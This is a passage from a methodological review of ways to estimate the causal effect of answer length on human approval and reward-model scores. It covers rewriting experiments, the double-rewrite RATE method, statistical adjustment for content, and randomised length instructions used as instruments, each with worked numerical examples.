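For each post and each length, Gligorić and colleagues took the raters' majority vote. The baseline version beat the original for 65% of the posts. Shortened versions did even better with cuts of up to 30–40%, or down to about 165 characters, and cuts of 10–20% did best. Shortened versions continued to beat the unedited original until only 30–40% of its length was left.

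Extra care by the editors is unlikely to explain the result. Workers spent a median of 53.5 seconds on the most successful cut and 55.5 seconds on the two less successful cuts that followed it. The researchers also asked other workers to make some of the posts more likely to attract retweets, without mentioning length. Those workers shortened most of the posts, by a median of 16%, which is close to the best cut in the main experiment.

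The paper also reports that each of the 60 posts had at least one edited version that beat the original. This result is weaker than it sounds, because with nine versions of each post and 50 votes on each version, at least one version will nearly always win a majority by luck. If all the raters had voted at random, there would still have been about a 74% chance of finding such a version for every post.

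The votes are only indirect evidence about engagement, because raters predicted which version would get more retweets but did not retweet anything themselves. Gligorić and colleagues chose this question because it depends less on personal opinion than asking raters what they would share. They cite earlier work in which the majority of 39 workers correctly picked the more widely shared of two messages 73% of the time. But a prediction can also reflect a belief that short posts do well on Twitter. The preference for short versions was strongest among daily social media users, who may know better what spreads or may hold that belief more firmly.

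The three-question content check was also imperfect. One post described how a television series helped its author cope with addiction. A version cut to 30–40% of the original length won 54% of the votes against the original, although it had lost the point that addiction is hard. The shorter the version, the more likely it is that the check missed lost content.

Goldberg and colleagues instead lengthened text that experts had written for experts. They chose one peer review of each of ten papers submitted to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and padded it by hand. They repeated the summary in other sections, wrote out the reviewer's multiple-choice ratings as text, and copied in the paper's abstract. This increased the mean length from 268 words to 755. They then randomly assigned each of 458 researchers who had not seen the reviews to rate the quality of one, in either its original or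 padded form.

Padding raised the mean score from 3.73 to 4.29 on a seven-point scale, roughly 0.1 points per 100 words. A padded review had a 64% chance of outscoring its original, with ties split evenly (95% interval 60% to 69%). Among the individual criteria, coverage gained the most, at 0.83 points on a five-point scale, and understanding of the paper gained the least, at 0.25. Some of the gain in coverage may have come from copied summaries that made sections look fuller. But the padding added no new criticism or advice, so experienced readers rewarded text of very little value.

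The two experiments therefore had opposite results. Their materials differ a great deal, and a long review may suggest diligence in a way that a long social media post does not. The presentation could also matter, because raters of posts saw both versions side by side and could tell that the shorter one made the same points, while raters of reviews each saw only one version.

If visible redundancy is part of the explanation, side-by-side experiments will underestimate how much padding helps an answer that readers see alone, as in ordinary chat. They may also underestimate its effect on Arena votes, because the two answers shown together there come from different models and make different points, which makes surplus words harder to spot than in two versions of the same text. The safest choice is to test versions in the setting where the result will apply, which for Arena means pairing each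 version with another model's answer.

### Experiments with AI answers

Steyvers and colleagues varied both the length of AI explanations and the confidence they expressed. The researchers told the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of an answer. They gave no instruction about length for the long explanations, asked for as few words as possible for the short ones, and removed the reasoning for a third set, which had a median of nine words. This gave nine combinations of confidence and length, or styles. Each of the 179 participants saw 40 questions, each once and in one style, and every question appeared about equally often in each style across participants. This design separates the effect of length from the effects of stated confidence and question difficulty.

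The evidence that longer explanations raised trust is strong. The Bayes factor, which measures how much more likely the data are if two groups differ than if they do not, was 25 for long against short explanations and over 100 for short explanations against none. The Bayes factor for a difference in the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones was 0.23 when comparing long explanations with none, so the data were about four times more likely if there was no difference.

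The models wrote the long explanations from scratch instead of padding the short ones, so the long ones contained more reasoning as well as more words. The increase in trust is therefore the combined effect of both, and padding alone might have raised trust less. Even with the added reasoning, people were no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, which is more striking than if the explanations had only been padded.

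In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) also tested whether people could spot errors. They showed 24 professionals the same 15 items from a critical thinking test, each with an analysis and a conclusion by ChatGPT. Eight of the conclusions were right, and the researchers had planted errors in the other seven. After collecting the judgements, they sorted the outputs into three groups by length, which ranged from 42 to 150 words overall.

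| ChatGPT's conclusion | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 25% (13 to 42) | 54% (36 to 71) | 31% (17 to 49) |
| Right | 71% (53 to 85) | 81% (72 to 88) | 80% (54 to 93) |

The figures are the estimated shares of participants who judged the output correctly, with 95% intervals. People seem to have caught errors most often in medium-length outputs, as the researchers had predicted.

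This pattern is weak evidence for an effect of length, because each item appeared at only one length. The seven wrong outputs were spread over three groups, so an average group contained two or three items, and one unusually easy item could have produced the peak in the middle. Friedman and colleagues allowed for differences in item difficulty in their regression, but no regression can separate difficulty from length when the two never vary independently. The sample is also small. The 24 participants made an average of 56 judgements per length group on the wrong outputs, and even an intra-item correlation of 0.05 would reduce those to the equivalent of 26 independent ones. Having the same people judge every item helps to cancel differences between people, but not between items.

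Larger experiments have changed how much text people see without isolating length. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave 559 people ten problems in the style of a law school admission test. They randomly assigned each person to see only the AI system's answer, the answer with a summary of its reasoning, or the full reasoning followed by the answer. Summaries increased trust but did not change performance. People who saw the full reasoning from one wordy model performed worse than those who saw only the answer. The treatments also differed in content, and the full reasoning came before the answer instead of alongside it, so length, order or misleading steps could have caused the harm. Still, the result for summaries resembles that of Steyvers and colleagues, who used a different task and a third as many people.

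In *Shorter and Simpler*, 194 participants asked Google's Gemini about health topics. The study randomised whether they could, or had to, adjust the answers, for instance by making them shorter or longer. This identifies the effect of having control over the answers. People who could choose a length presumably chose one they liked, so their satisfaction does not show how they would respond to a length that someone else had set.

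The experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues comes closer to varying length alone. They took 100 questions from Chatbot Arena, produced a plain and a verbose version of an AI answer to each, and had three people judge every pair. AI systems that judge answers favoured the verbose version about 60% of the time. Human raters appear to have favoured it less. Averaged over the five features in the study, including length, having more of a feature had a correlation of −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with those of a reward model. This average does not show how people responded to length in particular, and with one majority verdict on each of 100 pairs, the human win rate for verbose answers would have a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Raters also saw both versions of the same answer side by side, which makes padding easy to see.

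Friedman and colleagues propose versions of 50, 100 and 150 words with the same information, and *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* calls for trials that vary length and concrete elaboration separately. One experiment could do both by adding an elaborated version with as many words as the padded one. In the constructed example, this would separate the 4 points due to extra words from the 20 due to added information.

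## Correcting for rewrites that change more than length

Writing long and short versions by hand is slow, so many researchers ask a language model to do it. The model rarely changes length alone. When Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o for rewrites, it also fixed typos, tidied formatting and added details. When asked to rewrite a question, GPT-4o often answered it.

Even harmless style edits can distort an estimate. Suppose a reward model gives each answer in the constructed example a score equal to its approval rate, and every rewrite also improves the style, which adds 3 points. A thin 200-word answer scores 44 and its 400-word rewrite scores 48 + 3 = 51, a 7-point gain that looks like an effect of 3.5 points per 100 words. A thorough 400-word answer scores 68 and its 200-word rewrite scores 64 + 3 = 67, a 1-point loss that looks like an effect of 0.5 points per 100 words.

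Polish always favours the rewrite, so it inflates the effect of length when the rewrite is the longer version and shrinks it when the rewrite is the shorter one. If three quarters of the sample is thin, the average is

0.75 × 3.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 2.75 points per 100 words

against a true effect of 2. With equal numbers of thin and thorough answers the average would be exactly 2, but only by luck. A larger sample would not remove the error, because it depends on the mix of answers and not on their number.

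### Rewriting every answer twice

RATE, Reber and colleagues' method, avoids this problem by comparing two rewrites of each answer instead of comparing a rewrite with the original. The model rewrites the answer to the other length, then rewrites the result back to the original length.

Let R(y) be the reward model's score for answer y, L(y) the longer version that the rewriter produces, and S(y) the shorter version. The estimated effect of length for one answer is then:

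| Original answer | With one rewrite | With two rewrites (RATE) |
|---|---|---|
| Short | R(L(y)) − R(y) | R(L(y)) − R(S(L(y))) |
| Long | R(y) − R(S(y)) | R(L(S(y))) − R(S(y)) |

Averaging over the short answers gives the effect on the untreated, and averaging over the long ones gives the effect on the treated.

In the constructed example, both rewrites are polished, so the 3 points cancel:

| Original answer | Original score | After one rewrite | After two rewrites | Effect with one rewrite | Effect with RATE |
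|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin, 200 words | 44 | 51 | 47 | 7 | 4 |
| Thorough, 400 words | 68 | 67 | 71 | 1 | 4 |

RATE finds 4 points per 200 words for both kinds of answer, which is the true 2 points per 100 words.

The general argument divides an answer's features into three groups: its length, the features Z that rewriting never changes (such as the topic), and the features ξ that rewriting may change (such as typos). It then makes two assumptions. One is that the rewriter makes the same kinds of incidental change in both directions. Each rewrite draws a new ξ from a single distribution, whether the rewriter is lengthening or shortening. The other is additivity, which means that the score is a sum

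R = A(length, Z) + B(ξ)

so that typos, for example, cost the same in a long answer as in a short one. For a short original, RATE's comparison is then

R(L(y)) − R(S(L(y))) = [A(long, Z) + B(ξ₁)] − [A(short, Z) + B(ξ₂)]

where ξ₁ and ξ₂ come from the first and second rewrites. They have the same distribution, so B(ξ₁) and B(ξ₂) have the same average and cancel over many answers. That leaves A(long, Z) − A(short, Z), the effect of length. With a single rewrite, the original's own features ξ₀ take the place of ξ₂, and the average of B(ξ₁) − B(ξ₀) remains. In the example, that remainder is the 3 points for polish.

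RATE assumes that a second rewrite adds no polish beyond the first. If it added another 3 points, the thin answers would score 50 after two rewrites, and RATE would estimate an effect of 1 point instead of 4. Additivity would fail if polish were worth 3 points in a 200-word answer and 5 in a 400-word one. RATE would then estimate 6 points, which is the correct effect of length for polished answers but not for the answers as people originally wrote them.

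### Tests with a known answer

To check the method against a known effect, Reber and colleagues estimated how much a reward model's score for a film review depends on whether the review starts with a vowel, which should not matter. They then added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel. In one review with typos in 30% of its words, GPT-4o fixed them in the first rewrite, and the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. The second rewrite left the score unchanged. An analyst using only one rewrite would mistake the 2-point rise for a penalty on opening vowels.

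As the researchers added more typos, the raw comparison and the single-rewrite estimate both became more negative, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero. RATE did not need the rewriter to fix every typo. In another review, GPT-4o corrected the opening but left the other typos in both rewrites, so their effects also cancelled out.

Reber and colleagues also tested the effect of length. As the reward, they used the output of a program that classifies reviews as positive or negative, which should not depend on length. They drew samples of about 9,000 reviews in which length was increasingly correlated with sentiment, until every positive review was long and every negative one short. As the correlation grew, the raw comparison showed a growing apparent effect of length. Rewriting once gave estimates near zero that drifted downwards, while RATE's estimates stayed near zero. This was a fairly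 easy test, because a sentiment classifier's output should change little when a rewrite invents or drops a neutral fact.

On several leading reward models, raw comparisons gave much larger effects of length than RATE did. Reber and colleagues suggest that the "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of raw comparisons. They also examined a reward model built to remove the length bias of an earlier one, and RATE showed less improvement than the raw comparison did.

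The paper prints eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations, with the scores of each version. With one rewrite, the longer version scores higher in all eight cases, by 0.0188 on average. With two rewrites, it scores higher in five, by 0.0020 on average. Eight answers are too few to estimate an effect, but they show how much of an apparent preference for length can come from rewriting.

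A ninth ELI5 example, printed in full, explains why shaking your limbs after a stretch feels good. The original has about 71 words and scores 0.113, the longer version has 117 words and scores 0.127, and the version shortened again has 56 words and scores 0.138. Length seems to help when the longer version is compared with the original, but to hurt when it is compared with the shortened version, as RATE does. The second rewrite cut the text below its original length, so the versions RATE compares differ by 61 words, rather than the 46 that the first rewrite added. To express a result in points per 100 words, an analyst should divide the average score difference by the average length difference between those versions, in hundreds of words.

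All of these results concern reward models, not people. A reward model can score any number of versions, and rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60. People's ratings are noisier and far more expensive, and people may prefer different responses from the ones a reward model scores highly.

Bharadwaj and colleagues used RATE's double rewrites to make the plain and verbose answers they showed to human raters. The raters preferred the longer version in only 33.7% of comparisons, excluding ties and split votes, which is too low to be explained by chance. But the researchers always lengthened first and shortened second, so the shorter version had been through one more rewrite. This may have helped it if each rewrite adds polish.

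### When lengthening and shortening cause different errors

For length in particular, the rewriter is unlikely to make the same incidental changes in both directions. It has to leave something out when it shortens an answer, but when it lengthens one it needs new material and may invent it, as when it added a recommended 30 minutes a day to the exercise answer.

In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) found an imbalance of this kind for other features, such as answering directly before giving context. They asked a language model to add a feature to one answer or remove it from another, and an AI judge rated the quality of the rewrites. Simple rewrites averaged 9.38 out of 10 when adding a feature and 7.97 when removing one. A more careful procedure brought both averages above 9, so better instructions can narrow the gap.

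RATE compares the text just before the second rewrite with the text just after it, so a change in content biases the estimate only if the second rewrite makes that change. If lengthening adds a fact and shortening keeps it, both versions contain the fact and its effect cancels. If shortening deletes the fact, the estimated effect of length includes the effect of losing it.

In the eight ELI5 examples, two rewrites raised the scores of all four short answers and lowered the average score of the four long ones. This could be harmless if it happened because added material remained after shortening and deleted material was not restored. But the short answers could also have been sloppier to begin with.

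In one harmful case, polish still adds 3 points to the reward model's score, but lengthening also adds details worth 4 points, and shortening deletes details worth 4 points.

| Original answer | Original score | After one rewrite | After two rewrites | RATE's estimate per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin, 200 words | 44 | 48 + 3 + 4 = 55 | 44 + 3 = 47 | 4 |
| Thorough, 400 words | 68 | 64 + 3 − 4 = 63 | 68 + 3 = 71 | 4 |

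The estimate is twice the true effect, but the scores don't show the error. Thin and thorough answers yield the same estimate. After two rewrites, each answer scores 3 points more than the original, the same gain as when RATE worked.

A researcher can look for warning signs by listing the claims in the two versions that RATE compares, using the kind of checklist that catches lost content in human rewrites. In the harmful case, every longer version contains claims that its shorter partner lacks. Comparing the original with the final rewrite would miss these added claims if the second rewrite deleted exactly what the first had added.

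The same lists can help correct the estimate. Suppose each claim is worth 1 point, and the shortening step deletes four claims from some answers, two from others and none from the rest. The gaps in score are then 8, 6 and 4 points. A regression of the gap on the number of missing claims predicts a gap of 4 points when no claims are missing, which is the true effect of length. Real claims differ in value, so the correction would be rougher. It also requires a measure of content, which rewriting was supposed to make unnecessary, but comparing two versions of one answer is much easier than grading the thoroughness of unrelated answers.

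### Adjusting for content instead of rewriting it

A researcher can also let people rate texts as they are, then adjust statistically for everything other than length. *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Imai and Nakamura, 2026) does this with a language model's internal representation, the numbers that the model computes as it produces a text. The researcher can have an open model such as Llama 3 generate the texts or repeat existing ones word for word, and save these numbers.

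The full representation is too detailed to use as a control. It determines the text and therefore its length, so no two texts could have the same representation and different lengths. Imai and Nakamura train a neural network to condense the representation R into a smaller summary f(R) that, together with the treatment, predicts readers' responses. With "long" as the treatment, the effect would be

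E[μ₁(f(R)) − μ₀(f(R))]

where μ₁ is the expected response to a long text with a given summary and μ₀ the expected response to a short one. A further step weights the texts by their estimated probability of being long, which makes the result less sensitive to errors in the predictions.

In one experiment, voters rated randomly assigned biographies of political candidates from 0 to 100. From these ratings, the method estimated that a military background raised ratings by 4.9 points (95% interval 1.9 to 8.6). Two earlier methods, which learn their own summaries of the text, gave estimates of −4.3 and 45.7 points on the same data. The true effect is unknown, but 45.7 points is implausibly large.

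The method requires separability, which means that the treatment can change without changing any other feature that affects readers, and that those features don't determine the treatment. When Imai and Nakamura simulated data that broke this rule, every method they tried performed poorly. Military service is fairly easy to separate from the rest of a biography. Length is harder to separate, because an answer with 40 claims can't fit into 50 words. In the constructed example, thoroughness determines length completely, so a summary either omits thoroughness and leaves the bias in place, or includes it and leaves no equally thorough answers of different lengths to compare.

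Texts with an estimated probability of being long near 0 or 1 are a warning sign. Imai and Nakamura also suggest checking the estimates directly by rewriting some texts so that only the treatment changes, collecting new ratings and seeing whether the results agree. As they present it, the method requires that readers receive texts at random and that the treatment have two values, so it would not give a slope per 100 words from ordinary chat logs. They extend it to features as readers perceive them, which would include perceived length.

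In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) alter texts by adjusting features inside the language model as it writes, and acknowledge that this usually changes other features too. They control for these side effects with embeddings, which are detailed numerical summaries of a text. To try to keep the embeddings from revealing the treatment, they first subtract from each number whatever the treatment predicts, a step called residualisation. In simulations, this brought the estimates considerably closer to the truth than using the full embeddings.

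Residualisation makes sense when the treatment varies largely independently of the content. In ordinary answers, it could remove information the analyst needs. In the earlier variant of the example, where thin and thorough answers overlap at 300 words, adding a perfect record of thoroughness to the regression cut the estimate from 7.0 points per 100 words to the true value of 2.0. If the analyst first subtracts the part of that record that length predicts, the remainder is uncorrelated with length, and a linear regression gives 7.0 again.

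Lin and colleagues accept that any summary leaves something out and calculate how much the omission could matter. They weight the texts so that those with and without the treatment have the same mix of measured content, and then bound the remaining error:

|bias| ≤ σ × ν × C_Y × C_D

Here σ is the typical error in predicting readers' responses from the treatment and the measured content, and ν is the typical size of the weights. The analyst chooses C_Y², the share of the unexplained variation in responses that the omitted features account for, and C_D², the proportion by which including those features would increase the average squared weight.

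Suppose there are equal numbers of 200-word and 400-word answers, 80% of the long ones and 20% of the short ones are thorough, and the analyst has no measure of content. The approval rates are 64% and 48%, a gap of 16 points, while the true effect is 4. In this case σ is 0.49 and ν is 2, and the correct values for thoroughness are 0.163 for C_Y and 0.75 for C_D. The bound is

0.49 × 2 × 0.163 × 0.75 = 0.12

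or 12 points. The effect must therefore lie between 4 and 28 points, and the true value is at the very bottom of that range.

A real analyst would not know C_Y and C_D, so Lin and colleagues also report a robustness value, which is the estimate divided by σν. This is how large the product of C_Y and C_D would have to be to reduce the estimate to zero. In this example it is 0.16 / 0.98 = 0.163. The actual product is smaller, at 0.122, so the analyst would correctly conclude that length helps but could still be badly wrong about the size of the effect.

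A more detailed summary of the text usually lowers σ because it predicts responses better, but it can raise ν because it also predicts the treatment better. Lin and colleagues call this a trade-off between fidelity and overlap. The trade-off is likely to be severe for length, since a detailed summary of an answer reveals a good deal about the answer's length.

### Pairs for testing and retraining reward models

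A developer may want to stop a reward model from relying on length without first estimating the size of the effect. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) creates two kinds of rewrite for this purpose. Content-fixed rewrites change an answer's length by adding or removing filler and repetition. Length-fixed rewrites change an answer's facts or level of detail but keep its length about the same.

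Kim and colleagues took 50,000 pairs of answers in which the preferred answer was clearly longer, and used GPT-4o mini to produce about 470,000 rewrites of each kind. A reward model then compared the content-fixed rewrites with the other answer in the original pair. They classed a pair as length-biased if matching the lengths reversed the reward model's preference in more than half of these comparisons, which happened in 23,651 of 49,861 pairs (47.4%).

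That figure does not estimate the effect of length, because the number of reversals also depends on how close the original scores were. A 4-point effect can reverse a 2-point lead but not a 24-point one. The sample also included only pairs in which the longer answer had won. Kim and colleagues rewrote each answer once, so polish added or content lost in the rewriting could also cause a reversal. An automatic filter checked whether the meaning was preserved, but it passed more than 99% of the content-fixed rewrites, so either the rewriting was excellent or the filter was lenient.

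The reward model may also have been too weak for the test. Kim and colleagues used one based on OpenLLaMA-3B. Their baseline, a related model, scored 0.486 on RewardBench, where guessing scores about 0.5. If a model's scores are mostly noise, about half of its preferences will reverse regardless of what the rewrites change.

Kim and colleagues retrained the baseline reward model on the pairs, which raised its agreement with voters from 24.9% to 49.3% on Arena votes that a much shorter answer had won. A language model trained with the new reward model wrote answers about half as long as one trained with the baseline, and its length-controlled win rate was 37.2%, compared with 19.0%. The retraining clearly weakened the preference for long answers, but 49.3% is about what guessing would achieve, so the reward model had not learned to recognise when the shorter answer was better.

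Mathematics allows a stricter test because researchers can check whether an answer is still correct after rewriting. Fein and colleagues relied on this when they found that some reward models favour verbose correct answers and others penalise them. The wrong answers in the comparison were about as long as the concise correct ones, so length gave little help in telling wrong answers from concise correct ones. However, the researchers rewrote only the correct answers, and only once, so the measured bias includes any other change in style that came with the extra words.

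The same limitation affects their remedy. Fein and colleagues averaged the reward model's activations over the verbose answers, subtracted the average over the concise ones, and removed the resulting direction from the activations before the model computed its score. This reduced the bias in both directions without a significant loss of accuracy on a general benchmark. But the direction reflects everything that differed between the two sets of answers, including polish. If the concise set were instead made by shortening the verbose answers again, both sets would be polished and the difference would no longer include polish, as long as the second rewrite did not add more.

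## Using random nudges to length as instruments

Rewriting answers, by hand or with a language model, produces text that no product would otherwise have shown its users. A developer can instead let the live model write every answer and nudge it towards brevity in a random half of conversations. The nudge will shorten some answers a lot and others hardly at all, but it can still serve as an instrument if the developer compares its effect on approval with its effect on length.

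Suppose that in the constructed example a hidden instruction removes 100 words from every answer and changes nothing else. Thin answers now have 100 words and a 42% approval rate, and thorough answers have 300 words and a 66% approval rate. Average approval is 54% with the instruction and 56% without it. Dividing the 2-point fall by the 100-word cut gives 2 points per 100 words, the true effect. Thoroughness distorted the raw slope of 12, but it doesn't distort this estimate because both halves of the traffic started with the same mix of thin and thorough answers.

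### Three conditions and a ratio

*Mining Causality* (Han, 2024), a paper on using language models to find instruments, gives three conditions for a valid instrument. Relevance means the nudge changes length. Independence means the nudge is unrelated to how readers would respond to an answer of any given length, which random assignment ensures. Exclusion means the nudge affects approval only through length, so Y(w, z) = Y(w), where Y is approval, w is length, and z is 1 if the nudge is on and 0 if it is off.

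An analyst can check relevance by comparing the lengths of nudged and ordinary answers. Han notes that researchers generally can't test exclusion and have to argue for it from what they know about the setting.

To derive the estimate, let W be length in hundreds of words, β the effect of 100 words, and U everything else that influences approval:

Y = α + βW + U

Averaging this equation over the nudged answers (Z = 1) and the ordinary ones (Z = 0), then subtracting, gives

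E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0] = β (E[W | Z = 1] − E[W | Z = 0]) + (E[U | Z = 1] − E[U | Z = 0])

Independence and exclusion make the last bracket zero. If τ is the nudge's effect on approval and π its effect on length, known as the first stage, then

β = τ / π

In the example, τ is −2 points and π is −1, so β is 2.

Two-stage least squares extends this ratio to handle several nudges and other recorded variables, such as the topic of the prompt. The first regression predicts the length of each answer from the nudges and the other variables, and the second predicts approval from the predicted length and those same variables. With a single nudge and no other variables, the predicted lengths in the example are 300 and 200 words, the approval rates are 56% and 54%, and the slope is again 2 percentage points per 100 words. Running the two regressions separately gives the wrong standard errors, so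 analysts should use statistical software that runs them together.

The ratio is also useful in rewriting experiments. If writers aim for 200 and 400 words but produce 220 and 380, the assigned target is an instrument for the actual length. Approval differs by 3.2 points over an actual difference of 160 words, so the estimated effect is 2 points per 100 words, provided that the writers kept the content the same.

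### Which answers the estimate describes

If the effect of length varies, the ratio gives more weight to answers that the nudge changes more. Let s be the number of words, in hundreds, that the nudge removes from an answer, and let β now vary from answer to answer. The nudge lowers approval of each answer by sβ, so the ratio is

E[sβ] / E[s]

The economists Guido Imbens and Joshua Angrist established this interpretation in 1994 for treatments that people either receive or do not, and later extended it to treatments with many levels, such as length.

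In the earlier variant of the example, extra words did nothing for thin answers and were worth 4 points per 100 words for thorough ones. Suppose a "be brief" instruction removes 50 words from each thin answer and 150 from each thorough one. The simple average effect is 2 points per 100 words, but the ratio is

(0.5 × 0 + 1.5 × 4) / (0.5 + 1.5) = 3

This figure is sensible for predicting how the same instruction would affect similar traffic, but it would mislead a developer who wanted to lengthen thin answers.

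The weighted average also requires monotonicity, which means that the nudge never lengthens some answers while shortening others. An instruction to write about 250 words violates this because it adds 50 words to the thin answers and removes 150 from the thorough ones. Average length falls by 50 words and average approval by 3 points, so the ratio is 6 points per 100 words, which is larger than the effect on any answer. Asking for answers shorter than usual is safer than naming a target. A developer can also check for violations by generating several answers to each prompt with and without the nudge, then looking for prompts where the nudged answers are longer on average.

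### Weak nudges

When a nudge barely changes length, the ratio divides by a number close to zero, so small chance differences in approval produce very large estimated effects. Suppose each half of the traffic supplies 10,000 independent votes, which gives the difference in approval a standard error of 0.7 points. For the instruction that removes 100 words, the 95% interval is 0.6 to 3.4 points per 100 words. An instruction that removes 5 words would change approval by only 0.1 points, far too little to detect.

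The usual interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, can be badly wrong for a weak instrument because the ratio does not follow a normal distribution. A test that Theodore Anderson and Herman Rubin published in 1949 avoids the division. The analyst picks a possible slope b and subtracts its contribution, bW, from every vote Y. If b is the true slope and the instrument is valid, the remainder Y − bW has the same average in both halves of the traffic. The Anderson–Rubin interval contains every b for which the two averages do not differ significantly.

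For the 5-word instruction, if the differences in length and approval are exactly as expected, the interval runs from −36 to 31 points per 100 words. For a 2-word instruction, the test cannot reject any slope, so the interval is unbounded. This is appropriate because the experiment contains almost no information about the effect of length.

Analysts often judge the strength of an instrument by its first-stage F-statistic, which for a single nudge is the squared ratio of its effect on length to that effect's standard error. By a traditional rule, F should be at least 10. The 5-word instruction has an F of about 12.5, so it passes even though its interval is useless. With many weak nudges, such as dozens of differently worded instructions, the two-stage least squares estimate is also biased towards the raw slope, by roughly the raw slope's error divided by F. In the example, where the raw slope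 is 10 points too high, an F of 10 would leave the estimate about 1 point too high.

The strength of a length instruction depends on the model and the target. *LIFEBench* (2025) tested how well models follow such instructions, with limits from 16 to 8,192 words. At the 16-word limit, answers deviated from the stated length by an average of 1% for o3-mini and 131% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in thinking mode. An average above 100% means that some answers were more than twice as long as the limit. A developer therefore has to measure the first stage on the model and traffic in the study.

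### Votes between two answers

In a paired vote, the nudge can apply to either answer. If the developer assigns it to A and B independently, the ratio compares votes in which only A received the nudge with votes in which only B did:

β = [P(A wins | only A) − P(A wins | only B)] / (E[G | only A] − E[G | only B])

G is the length gap, A's length minus B's, in hundreds of words. Suppose the nudge removes 100 words, and A wins 48.5% of votes when only A's answer is nudged and 51.5% when only B's is. Between these two groups, A's win rate differs by 3 percentage points and the gap differs by 200 words, so each additional 100 words of gap raises A's win rate by 1.5 points. Any advantage A has for other reasons cancels out, because random assignment spreads it evenly over the two groups.

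This is an average slope. If voters mainly notice which answer is longer, as the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* may have done, most of the effect comes from votes in which the nudge changes which answer is longer. An analyst could make "A is longer" the treatment instead, but would then have to assume that the size of the length difference doesn't matter.

The two-stage argument relies on a linear model, so putting the predicted gap into the logistic formula is not enough to estimate the effect on the Bradley–Terry scale. A common alternative, the control function, keeps the actual gap and adds the part that the nudge does not explain as another variable. This requires extra assumptions about how that part relates to voters' other reasons for choosing an answer.

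### When the nudge changes more than length

Suppose the instruction also removes the thorough content from 10% of all answers. That content raises approval by 20 points, so average approval falls by another 2 points, for a total of 4. Dividing the total by the same 100 words gives an estimate of 4 points per 100 words, twice the true effect.

In general, let δ be the nudge's effect on approval through anything other than length. The total effect on approval is then τ = βπ + δ, and dividing by π gives

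ratio = β + δ / π

The second term is the bias. The table applies the formula to four instructions, all with a true effect of 2.

| What the instruction does | π, in hundreds of words | δ, in points | τ, in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes 100 words | −1 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Removes 100 words and strips content from 10% of answers | −1 | −2 | −4 | 4 |
| Removes 20 words and strips content from 5% of answers | −0.2 | −1 | −1.4 | 7 |
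| Removes 100 words, and the shorter wait adds 1 point | −1 | +1 | −1 | 1 |

A weak nudge magnifies the bias from any violation because π is in the denominator. In the third row, the side effect is half as large as in the second, but the bias is two and a half times as large.

If the developer can put limits on δ, the formula gives limits on the effect. Rearranging it gives β = (τ − δ) / π. With the observed values τ = −4 and π = −1, this becomes

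β = 4 + δ

If the direct effect δ lies between −2 and 0 points, the effect of length is between 2 and 4 points per 100 words. The true effect in the example is 2, the bottom of this range, because the instruction's direct effect was −2, the most harmful value the assumption allowed. With 10,000 votes in each half, sampling error widens the range to about 0.6 to 5.4. If the shorter wait could also help, raising the upper limit on δ to +1, the upper limit on the effect of length rises from 4 to 5 before sampling error.

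The limits on δ should come from evidence. A developer could check a sample of nudged and ordinary answers for missing claims, steps and warnings, and use a separate experiment to estimate how much approval such losses cost. A fixed delay would remove the effect of waiting. (Congestion at the provider, which changes the wait but not the text, is an instrument for waiting and not for length.)

Another check is to test the brevity instruction on prompts whose answers can't get shorter. If a user asks for a single date and the model already gives nothing else, the instruction should have no effect on approval. Any effect must come through tone, formatting or accuracy. Finding no effect is only partly reassuring, because these answers also have little content to lose.

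Several instruments allow a formal test, because valid ones should give the same estimate if the effect of length is constant. But instruments can also agree because they share a flaw. If a stronger instruction removes 200 words and strips content from 20% of answers, approval falls by 8 points, and the ratio is again 4 points per 100 words. Two valid nudges can also disagree, because they may shorten different kinds of answers and so average different effects.

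### How length instructions change answers

A randomised "be brief" instruction is easy to implement and often has a strong first stage, but it may violate the exclusion restriction by changing more than length. In *Remembered as Brief*, a cue that the user liked short answers led the model to omit some decision-critical items along with many optional ones. Imai and Nakamura warn that telling a model to change one concept may change others that usually accompany it.

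An experiment in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, 2026) tests this on systems that look up documents and answer from them. It used 50 questions and kept the retrieved passages, model and settings the same. Only the guidance on length varied, asking for one short sentence, giving no guidance, or asking for detail with supporting facts. GPT-5.1 then judged faithfulness, the share of an answer's claims that the passages support.

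| Instruction | Mean length in tokens | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| One short sentence | 40 | 0.823 |
| No guidance on length | 62 | 0.862 |
| In detail, with supporting facts | 249 | 0.644 |

Levy and colleagues attribute the lower faithfulness of detailed answers to the larger number of claims to check. But faithfulness is the share of claims that the passages support, so adding claims lowers it only if the passages support the added claims less often. If claims grow in proportion to tokens and each detailed answer includes everything in the short one, the passages would support roughly 61% of the added claims, compared with 82% of the original ones. The request for detail changed what the answers said and how well the passages supported it.

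Whether faithfulness rises or falls depends on the prompt's wording. In a separate comparison, Levy and colleagues replaced a one-sentence instruction with one that asked the model to cite a passage for each claim and to admit when the passages were insufficient. This prompt also encouraged longer answers, but faithfulness rose from 0.613 to 0.774. An analyst who used each long-answer prompt separately as an instrument for the effect of length on faithfulness would get estimates with opposite signs.

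These results matter for approval only to the extent that readers notice unsupported claims or the style that comes with them. They matter more for accuracy and understanding, which the instruction affects directly if it changes faithfulness.

Length instructions can also affect scores that are adjusted to remove the effect of length. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), changing the requested length moved one model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval between 23% and 29%. Either the adjustment was imperfect or the instruction changed something else that affected the judge's scores. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) proposes prompting models for shorter or longer answers when their answers naturally vary too little in length for such adjustments to work. The same concern applies there, because the prompts would change the content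 as well as the length.

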